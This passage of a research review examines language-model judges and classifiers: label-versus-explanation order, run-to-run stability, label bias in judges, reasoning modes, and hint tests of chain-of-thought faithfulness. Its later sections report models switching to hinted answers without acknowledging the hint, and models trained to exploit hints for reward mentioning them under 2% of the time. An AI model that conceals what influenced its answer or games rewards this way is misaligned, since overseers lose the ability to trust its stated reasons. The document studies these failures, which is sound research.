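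More recently, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) looked for the same problem in judge models. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, they had five open models with seven to nine billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most of their experiments, both summaries came from the same language model, so neither was likely to be much better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. In some runs, the judge saw one summary labelled as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional summarising program.

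They compared three ways of judging:

- *Direct*: give a verdict and then a brief explanation.
- *Criteria-guided*: assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- *Evidence-first*: write notes on the same criteria with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, then decide.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the summary labelled as a language model's, both when the labels were absent and when they were shown. The shifts are calculated from Tapwal and colleagues' counts. Two differ from the published figures, but the pattern is the same.

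| Judge | Direct | Shift (points) | Criteria-guided | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 100% | +46 | 9.7% → 68.0% | +58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 86% | +39 | 11.0% → 66.0% | +55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 100% | +45 | 20.6% → 92.0% | +71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 75% | +29 | 16.8% → 86.7% | +69.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% → 100% | +49 | 14.2% → 80.5% | +66.3 |

The shift was larger with criteria for all five judges, and Tapwal and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning made them more susceptible to the labels. But the direct judges never declared a tie, so they already preferred each summary about half the time without labels. Their preference could rise by only about 50 points, and for three of them it reached 100%. The criteria-guided judges had called most pairs ties without labels, so their preference had far more room to rise. With the labels visible, four of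 the five judges preferred the favoured summary more often under the direct method than with criteria. The result therefore depends on whether one measures the change in preference or the final preference.

It is also unclear whether the criteria-guided judges explained first. Tapwal and colleagues describe notes and scores coming before the verdict, but their printed prompt puts the verdict first, followed by an explanation of two to four sentences. If the judges followed it as printed, they used the decide-first order with a list of criteria.

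Another experiment gives better evidence that criteria can make matters worse. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing the facts. These changes shifted criteria-guided judges towards that summary by 8 to 14 points and direct judges by 4 to 11, and neither method was near its ceiling. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward a confident tone. The criteria-guided explanations also matched the padding or the tone more often, perhaps because a list of criteria lets the judge justify an irrelevant preference in acceptable terms, such as by describing padding as "completeness".

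Showing the labels raised the evidence-first judges' preference for the favoured summary by at most one percentage point in any of these tests. These judges give their reasons before the verdict, so explaining first doesn't have to make a judge more susceptible to labels. The quotations and the separate scoring step may matter more than the order. However, these judges declared a tie in 82 to 94% of the unlabelled comparisons. That was probably right for such similar summaries, but the method still needs a test on pairs where one summary is clearly better.

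The explanations could change even when the verdict didn't. In comparisons where the verdict was the same with and without labels, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25 to 35% of Llama's used wording that fitted the label. For the other three judges, the share was 10% or less. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and an automatic comparison of wording can misclassify individual explanations, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between judges.

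If a team knows that some information should not affect the label, it can remove that information before the model sees the case. A judge that doesn't know who wrote a summary can't favour it because of its author, whether the judge's reasons come before or after the label. A loan classifier is harder to protect, because it may infer the applicant's district from her employer or bank branch even after the team has deleted her address.

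## Which order gives more stable labels and reasons?

Neither order has a proven advantage in stability. Few experiments have run the same cases repeatedly in both orders with the prompt otherwise unchanged, and their results are mixed. Calculations can show how each order spreads a model's uncertainty over labels and reasons, but not how uncertain a real model is.

### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose a model labels one case many times, with sampling. Take any two of those runs and compare them in three ways:

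- *Label agreement*: how often do they have the same label?
- *Rationale agreement*: how often do they give the same main reason?
- *Rationale agreement within a label*: when they have the same label, how often do they give the same main reason?

Someone has to judge what counts as the same main reason, because two sampled rationales rarely match word for word.

If each reason supports only one label, two runs that give the same reason also give the same label. Runs then can't agree on reasons more often than on labels, whichever comes first, so reasons will usually look less stable. This isn't always a fault, since a loan application may have two good grounds for refusal and the model may mention a different one each time.

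Consistent reasons for the same label matter most to someone who questions a decision. If a lender refuses an applicant twice, first because of her debts and then because of her irregular income, the label is stable, but she doesn't know what to change.

### Adding up the rationales

In the explain-first order, the overall probability of a label is a sum over all the rationales the model might write:

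p(y | x) = Σ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Suppose a model accepts or rejects grant proposals, and for one proposal it has three possible rationales, with these invented probabilities:

| Rationale | Probability | Label that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The budget lacks detail | 0.4 | reject |
| The team has done similar work | 0.3 | accept |
| The method suits the question | 0.3 | accept |

The probability of "accept" is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, so 60% of sampled runs give that label. If the three rationales start with different words, greedy decoding always produces the one about the budget and the label "reject".

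Greedy decoding picks one token at a time and doesn't compare whole rationales, so their wording can determine the label. If both favourable rationales started with "The" and the unfavourable one with "Its", "The" would have a probability of 0.6, so the model would pick it and accept the proposal.

Suppose a decide-first prompt gives the same overall probabilities. The first token is "accept" with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding outputs "accept". When each label is a single token, greedy decoding always gives the most probable label in the decide-first order, but may not in the explain-first order. This doesn't make decide-first more accurate, since the right label may be "reject".

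With sampling, the model would accept the proposal 60% of the time with either prompt, so the labels would be equally unstable. Moving the label changes its stability only if it also changes the model's label probabilities, as it often does.

In the grant example, label agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and rationale agreement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Agreement within a label is 0.34 / 0.52 ≈ 0.65. Two other invented classifiers show how far the three measures can diverge:

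| Classifier | Label agreement | Rationale agreement | Rationale agreement within a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant example | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Accepts 60% of the time, with one fixed reason for each label | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Accepts 95% of the time, with four equally likely reasons to accept and one to reject | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The last classifier has the most stable labels and the least stable reasons. Either order could produce any of these rows.

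### What a majority vote changes

A team can run the model several times and take the most common label (a technique also called self-consistency, though not in Parcalabescu and Frank's sense). For the grant proposal, the vote gives these results:

| Runs per vote | Vote is "accept" | Two separate votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

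Voting over five runs barely helps on a case this close. With many runs, the vote settles on "accept", the opposite of what greedy decoding gives in the explain-first order. In the decide-first order, a team that can see the label token's probability can skip the vote, because the most probable label would win with enough runs.

Voting makes the label more stable whether or not the label is correct. If the proposal should be rejected, a single run is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 25 runs is right only 15% of the time. Voting also doesn't produce a single rationale, since about half of the accepting runs will cite the proposal's team and the other half its method.

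Voting across repeated runs helps little if the runs already agree. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports this for three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored conversations against a list of criteria. Agreement between runs was 0.886 to 0.969 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with human raters, on a similar scale, was 0.56 to 0.75. Voting can't remove the many departures from the human scores that the models repeated across runs.

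Agreement among models can also hide ambiguity. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three examiners and 26 language models graded answers from a Thai bar examination. The grading rules didn't specify how to mark an answer that reached the correct conclusion but omitted a decisive legal citation. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the stricter examiner. A team that saw only the models' scores would have little reason to suspect that the examiners disagreed.

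### Where the doubt goes

When the model explains first, the label's probability after the rationale can be near 0 or 1 even if the case is borderline. In the grant example, it is exactly 0 after the remark about the budget and exactly 1 after either of the other remarks. No single run shows the overall probability of 0.6, because the uncertainty is about which rationale the model will write.

To measure how much of the doubt lies there, write *p* for the overall probability of "accept" and *pₑ* for its probability after rationale *e*. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

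p(1 − p) = average of pₑ(1 − pₑ) + variance of pₑ

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the model has written a rationale, and the second is the uncertainty about which rationale it will write. Suppose the budget rationale leads to "accept" with probability 0.05 and each of the other two does so with probability 0.95. Then *p* is 0.59, and the equation becomes 0.242 ≈ 0.048 + 0.194. About 80% of the uncertainty comes from the choice of rationale, and a reader who checks the label's probability after one rationale sees only the other 20%.

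Real rationales often have this effect because they mostly support one side and may end with a verdict that the label then repeats. A rationale that sets out both sides without reaching a conclusion would leave the probability closer to the middle. Sun describes how to guide a model towards rationales that explain its uncertainty by citing agreements and conflicts in the input.

Measurements fit the derivation. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident in their labels after an explanation. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely judge models spread their probabilities over scores from 1 to 9 when they scored responses directly or after a brief explanation. On one of the two test sets, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points after one.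 The spread was narrower after an explanation in every comparison the paper reports for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama's choices between two responses remained considerably uncertain.

Wang, Zhang and Choi generated each explanation with greedy decoding, so their figures measure only the uncertainty about the label that remains after one explanation. To include the uncertainty that comes from variation between explanations, one would have to sample many explanations and average the label probabilities that follow them.

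The spread that an explanation removes from the score distribution can be useful. When models scored responses one at a time and the score was the average of the probability distribution, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy on the same test set by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The gain was 1.4 points when the score was the most probable one. But small models that had to choose between two responses often needed the explanation. Without it, for example, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the other test set.

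This experiment compares an explanation with none, so it is only indirect evidence about the decide-first order, where the label also comes before any explanation. In that order, the label's probability can show the doubt directly. If "accept" has a probability of 0.6, a team can send the case to a person. Without access to probabilities, the team can sample the label repeatedly and stop each run before the rationale. In the explain-first order, every sample needs a complete rationale, and Siegel and colleagues note that the label's probability is harder to extract when the label isn't at the start of the output.

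A team that records only the most probable label discards this information. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes the same problem with numerical scores. Suppose a judge gives each of two responses a score of 3 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 gives the first a 4 and the second a 2. The most probable score is 3 for both, but their average scores are 3.4 and 2.6.

The label token's probability still needs checking against known answers. It is *calibrated* if, for example, about 60% of the labels given a probability of 0.6 are right. A model can give nearly all its labels a probability of 0.99 and still be wrong on a fifth of them.

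### Experiments that repeat cases in both orders

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, come closest to a direct comparison. They had four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times each. The prompts differed only in their output instruction, which requested the score alone, the score and then reasons, or reasons and then the score. Each instruction came in two formats, one with an example output and one with a description of the output. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for five of the eight pairs:

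| Model and format | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), description | 4.66 ± 1.15 | 5.78 ± 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), example | 5.49 ± 1.22 | 7.66 ± 0.81 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), description | 3.26 ± 1.11 | 5.34 ± 1.22 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), example | 7.55 ± 1.12 | 7.39 ± 0.90 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), description | 7.69 ± 1.06 | 7.54 ± 0.95 |

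Scores varied less with reasons first in three of these pairs and more in the other two. The standard deviations may not measure stability, though, because they may combine differences between runs with differences between the 25 dialogue sets. If they do, a model that gave every set the same score would have a standard deviation of zero but be useless as a judge.

The order had a clearer effect on mean scores. Putting the reasons first raised the mean score from the June version of GPT-4 by more than two points, even though the reasons were similar in both orders. Changing the order halfway through a project could therefore shift a team's scores more than rerunning the same prompt would.

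The prompt also contained special rules, such as prioritizing the number of issues over their impact. When Chen, Chu and Nakayama removed these rules for one dialogue set, most scores fell and the differences between the instructions shrank. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model follows such rules better when it writes its reasons first. They didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores may be better or worse. All four models date from 2023.

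A later experiment adds some evidence on rationales. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether 100 answers were correct, five times each, at temperature 0, a setting that approximates greedy decoding. All five verdicts were the same for every answer, but the explanations often cited different facts. In this test, label agreement was perfect and rationale agreement within a label was not. (With 100 answers and no changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%.)

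When Badshah and Sajjad told the judge to give only a verdict, 13% of verdicts changed between repeated evaluations. That is surprisingly high for temperature 0, where a one-word verdict should change only if the two options are almost equally probable. They also compared reasons first with verdict first and found no significant difference in accuracy or agreement scores, but they give no figures and don't report how often verdicts changed between runs in each order.

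*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that asking for explanations made judgments more consistent across languages. Like the test by Feng and colleagues, it compared asking for an explanation with not asking for one, and did not compare the two orders.

### How much repeated runs vary anyway

Stability depends so much on the task, the model and the settings that figures from different papers can't be used to compare the orders. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, of 0.99. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), models identified distorted patterns of thought in texts. GPT-4's kappa was 0.78 at temperature 0.5, and GPT-4o's was between 0.52 and 0.54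 at temperature 0.7. The higher temperature makes sampling more random.

Numerical ratings can vary even more. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent rating. Changing the instructions can also make one model less stable without affecting another. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), a change in scoring protocol raised the standard deviation between runs from 5.69 to 12.64 for Nemotron but left it near 3.1 for Gemma 4.

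Results also depend on the measure of consistency. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) counts a response as consistent only if a judge gives it exactly the same score, from 0 to 100, three times. The share of cases on which all runs agree falls as the number of runs rises, even if the model hasn't changed. In the grant example, two runs agree 52% of the time, three runs 28%, and ten runs less than 1%.

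A team can also check a model's reasons by asking it about them again. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) describes such a test on toxicity judgments. The models failed to uphold their stated reasons when prompted again, except for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which still gave some inconsistent responses.

A stable rationale isn't necessarily a faithful one. The loan classifier that was biased against one district could blame irregular income in every run.

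## Do reasoning-trained models change the comparison?

Reasoning-trained models do change the comparison, mainly because the order of label and explanation in the answer matters less once the model has reasoned. Even if the prompt asks for the label first, a reasoning-trained model can add up the loan applicant's debts in its trace, compare the total with the 40% limit, and then begin its answer with "refuse".

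The prompt still sets the order within the answer. If it asks for the explanation first, the model writes in this sequence, with *r* for the trace and *e* for the visible explanation:

p(r | x) · p(e | x, r) · p(y | x, r, e)

When the explanation comes before the label in the answer, the label can depend on both the explanation and the reasoning trace, but the model may already have chosen the label in the trace. If the trace ends with "43% is over the limit, so refuse", the model has a label in its context before it begins to explain. The explanation may then just justify that label, which is the usual worry about putting the label first.

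With reasoning-trained models, putting the label first also has fewer advantages. After a reasoning trace, as after a written rationale, the label's probability is a poor guide to how doubtful the case is, so a team that wants to measure the doubt has to sample several complete traces. Stopping the model right after the label still saves generating the visible explanation, but the model has already generated the trace by then.

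The reasoning trace doesn't necessarily determine the label, either. Probes have shown that some models lean towards a decision before they write the first word of the trace.

It is unclear how much the visible order still matters. A clean test would run one reasoning-trained model on the same cases in both visible orders and report the results for each order separately. Mayne and colleagues varied the order at random across their 18 models, but their main results pool the two orders. The direct comparison appears to be missing, and the experiments below give only indirect evidence.

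### What the user can see

Open models such as Qwen 3 output the whole trace. Many commercial models don't, and Mayne and colleagues could collect only the trace's length from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested. A user of these models sees the label, the visible explanation and perhaps a token count on the bill. The count might show that the model wrote 2,000 tokens before it answered, but not whether they were about the applicant's debts or her district.

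Some providers show a summary of the trace, but the summary can leave out factors that appear in the trace itself. If the summary doesn't mention the district, the trace still might. Hidden traces also rule out the most direct tests of causal dependence, because a team can't edit text it doesn't have.

### Reasoning on or off

Many models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. For classification, the results so far are mixed, and reasoning can make the model much slower.

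*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people had answered survey questions. It reports that reasoning changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, while each prediction took 3 times as long with Ministral 3, 5 times with Gemma 4 and 21 times with Qwen 3. In one subset of the tests, however, reasoning brought an improvement that was not reflected in the accuracy scores: the correlation between predicted and real answers rose in every comparison, at best from 0.504 to 0.590.

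Reasoning often made Qwen3 models less accurate at medical coding. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) describes a test where the models assigned standard diagnosis codes to German tumour diagnoses. Reasoning slowed the models down more than a hundredfold, so the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the test data. Training the models on coding examples nearly always worked better than reasoning. The task may be hard because the model has to learn a convention, as with the labelling rule in e-SNLI.

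Reasoning also lowered F1 for every model in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), which tested how well models recognise inputs that try to manipulate a chatbot. F1 combines the share of attacks a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. But the models used only light reasoning (a budget of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and the "low" setting for GPT models), so the result may not hold for longer reasoning.

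More capable models may benefit more from reasoning. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning modes in five model families that sorted astronomical alerts into five classes. Among the models that gained from reasoning, the stronger ones gained more.

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested ordinary text classification, and ran everything five times at a high temperature of 0.9. The table gives the mean accuracy of Qwen3-8B and its standard deviation across the five runs:

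| Task | Label only | Short chain of thought | Long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item (4 labels) | 78.5 ± 0.1% | 84.1 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.7% |
| Kind of answer a question needs (6 labels) | 80.2 ± 0.3% | 78.9 ± 0.6% | 87.1 ± 0.5% |
| Positive or negative film review | 92.1 ± 0.3% | 90.6 ± 0.3% | 92.5 ± 0.1% |
| Ironic tweet or not | 49.1 ± 0.4% | 66.5 ± 0.4% | 73.0 ± 0.2% |
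| Sarcastic tweet or not | 32.1 ± 0.2% | 58.6 ± 0.4% | 68.2 ± 0.3% |

Long reasoning made almost no difference on film reviews and a huge one on sarcasm. But 32% is far worse than tossing a coin between two labels, so without reasoning the model was probably giving one label much too often. Reasoning may have corrected that bias more than it helped the model understand the tweets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5% on the same tweets with no reasoning at all, and fell to 56.2% when it reasoned step by step. A team that sees a gain like Qwen's should check whether a clearer definition of the labels would achieve the same for less. (Guo and colleagues treat long reasoning as one of several prompting strategies, with up to 2,048 tokens, so this isn't a clean test of Qwen's built-in reasoning switch.)

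The standard deviations are weak evidence of whether individual labels are stable, because accuracy stays the same if ten labels change from right to wrong between runs and ten others change from wrong to right. Accuracy varied more with long reasoning on news topics and less on film reviews and irony. A proper test would compare the labels case by case, as in the calculations of label agreement for the grant proposal.

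Turning reasoning "off" also means different things for different models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, while OpenAI's "none" setting turns reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639 reasoning tokens per call. One model may therefore gain more than another from turning reasoning on just because the amount of reasoning increases more.

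### Do the visible explanations help to predict the next label?

Mayne and colleagues tested visible explanations on binary classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six of their seven datasets were tables of records, which they turned into short descriptions. The seventh consisted of driving dilemmas like the one with four men and four women.

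The study used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Because the second case also came from the data, it was usually more natural than one made by inserting a random word. The model under test labelled and explained the first case. Five other models, the *predictors*, then guessed how it would label the second, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

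The measure is *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, the predictors were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them. The explanations added 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, which gives an NSG of 35.6%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0% that they didn't help, and a negative value that predictors did better without them. Unlike the simulation precision that Chen and colleagues measured in 2023, NSG subtracts the accuracy predictors reach without explanations.

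All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The top score is interesting because the Gemma 3 models were the only ones in the study without reasoning training. Across the three strongest models in each family, the averages were:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
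| Gemma 3 (no reasoning training) | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

So reasoning training isn't necessary for a high score on this test. It may still help on some tasks. On the driving dilemmas, every Gemma model had a negative NSG, including −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The model families also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the table can't isolate its effect.

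The last column comes from testing whether the explanations contain anything that only the model itself could know. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same label. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, more than chance would explain, which suggests that models have some access to their own decisions. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained, so most of it seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which another model can also provide.

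Part of the benefit also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small change in the case changes the label. When the label stayed the same, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Stronger predictors made fewer such mistakes and gained less. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, improved by 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 for Qwen3-32B.

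### More reasoning, and traces as explanations

If reasoning made the visible explanation more faithful, more reasoning should raise NSG. Mayne and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning, from none to high. Claude's NSG rose slightly, and GPT-5.2's showed no trend. Within the eight commercial models, explanations that followed longer traces were very slightly less helpful, with correlations between −0.018 and −0.061. These correlations aren't evidence that long reasoning does harm, because harder cases may both lead to longer traces and be harder to predict. But the results make a large benefit unlikely, at least on these tasks.

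They also gave predictors the full Qwen 3 traces in place of the visible explanations. The traces helped, but the visible explanations consistently helped more. One possible reason is that the traces were more than five times as long. Another is that the prompt asked the model to explain its decision only in the visible answer, while a trace may cover ten features of a patient without indicating which one mattered. A reader trying to predict the model's decision on the next case may therefore do better with the visible explanation. Whether the same holds for commercial models is unknown, because their full traces weren't available.

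### When the explanation misleads every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors saw it and still guessed wrong. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, but lower for larger models such as GPT-5.2 (7.7%), Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%). GPT-5.2's reversal on the driving dilemma is one of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

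The misleading explanations mostly did not hide social bias. On the income task, changes to a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes to sex, race or age made no difference. The models apparently described their use of relevant features less reliably than their use of improper ones. This is only partly reassuring about the classifier biased against one district, because NSG is an average, and a model's explanations could hide a rare bias without lowering it much.

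Random variation explains part of the shortfall. If a model's label changes between runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely label would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The actual NSG was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

### Hints that change the answer

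NSG measures whether an explanation is useful in ordinary cases. A *hint test* checks whether the explanation reveals an influence that the model shouldn't have followed. Researchers run a question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. When the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues had used such hints on earlier models, whose explanations rarely mentioned them.

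*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones. All the models reasoned step by step before answering. In one test, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, D. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning cited the professor's opinion as an influence on the answer. Merely repeating the opinion didn't count.

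| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer planted in the model's own turn | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, mentioned the professor's influence in its reasoning only 7% of the time. On most hints, the reasoning-trained models mentioned the influence much more often. The exception is the last row, where an earlier answer swayed the models. This case is the most like decide-first, and even the reasoning-trained models almost never mentioned the influence. They did no better when they changed their answer after a user asked "Are you sure?"

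Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from what the training rewards. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a *reward model*, which scores the whole response, including the reasoning. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the reward models that developers used. If they are right, a visible explanation that developers train to please readers may reveal less about what influenced the answer than the trace behind it does.

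Later tests found that reasoning models acknowledged influences on their answers less often than Chua and Evans had found, or more often, depending on the measure. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

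Young adapted the same six hints for 12 open reasoning-trained models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Leaving out a hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each trace, and also used a second grader that searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three models. Finally, Young searched the trace and the visible answer separately for keywords such as "professor". The table gives the results for the eight models with published figures for both texts:

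| Model | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, phrases and panel | Keyword in trace | Keyword in visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
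| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Sonnet's rates for the other four models were between 56% and 63%. Model size hardly predicted the rates, but in the two model families where Young compared newer and older models, the newer ones scored higher.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. As judged by Sonnet, they acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. This matches Chua and Evans' test with planted answers, where models were also least likely to acknowledge the influence of an answer they had supposedly already given.

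### How much depends on the grader

DeepSeek-R1 alone has scored 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8% on tests of this kind. The hints differed, and the version of the model may have too, but the last two figures come from different graders scoring the same traces.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined this problem on all 10,276 cases. The phrase search alone put the overall rate at 74.4%, the phrases and panel at 82.6%, and Sonnet at 69.7%. The graders disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the phrases and panel found acknowledgment in 97.3% of traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 traces, only the former counted the professor as acknowledged, and in just two did only Sonnet. A trace can quote the professor, analyse the question and then give the professor's answer. The phrase search counts that as acknowledgment, while Sonnet had to judge whether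 the opinion was a reason for the answer. (The phrase search's own figures don't quite fit together. Its rates for the separate hints average about 82%, not 74.4%.)

In the second paper, the ranking of models depends on the grader, contrary to the claim in *Lie to Me* that it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrases and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. Someone choosing a model for its candour would therefore pick a different one depending on the grader.

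The gap between trace and visible answer is probably too large for the choice of grader to explain fully. On average, Young found keywords in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of visible answers, and concludes that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told the models to "select exactly one answer" and didn't ask for reasons, so some may have replied with little more than a letter and had no room to mention a professor. GPT-OSS-120B's 0.0% would be much more troubling if the prompt had asked it to explain its choice, and a team could easily run that version.

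This may also explain why the two kinds of test seem to give conflicting results about traces. Young found that traces revealed more than the visible answers, while Mayne and colleagues found the visible explanations more useful than the traces. Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation and tested relevant features, such as a patient's symptoms, whereas Young tested influences that a model has little reason to mention in its answer. A trace could be the better place to look for an improper influence even if the visible explanation better conveys the model's usual criteria.

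Hint tests may also become less informative as models improve. Mayne and colleagues object that these tests rely on a weakness in the model, since a model that ignores the hint leaves researchers no switched answers to examine. NSG still works for such a model, because a relevant change to the case should change some of the model's labels.

### Is reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Many influences shape a model's answer, and a short text has to leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits the hint might still truthfully describe some of the other influences. They offer three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models without reasoning training, and repeat most of the experiments on Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on.

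They first took reasoning that failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. With the black squares as the hint, this changed the answer in up to 72% of the failed cases in the experiments with larger models. With an answer key hidden in the prompt's metadata, the answer hardly ever changed, except for Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets.

Next, they sampled the reasoning many times. Suppose *n* runs switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs mentions it is

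faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16. For Qwen3-32B it rose with every kind of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the models often know about the hint but leave it out of a particular text.

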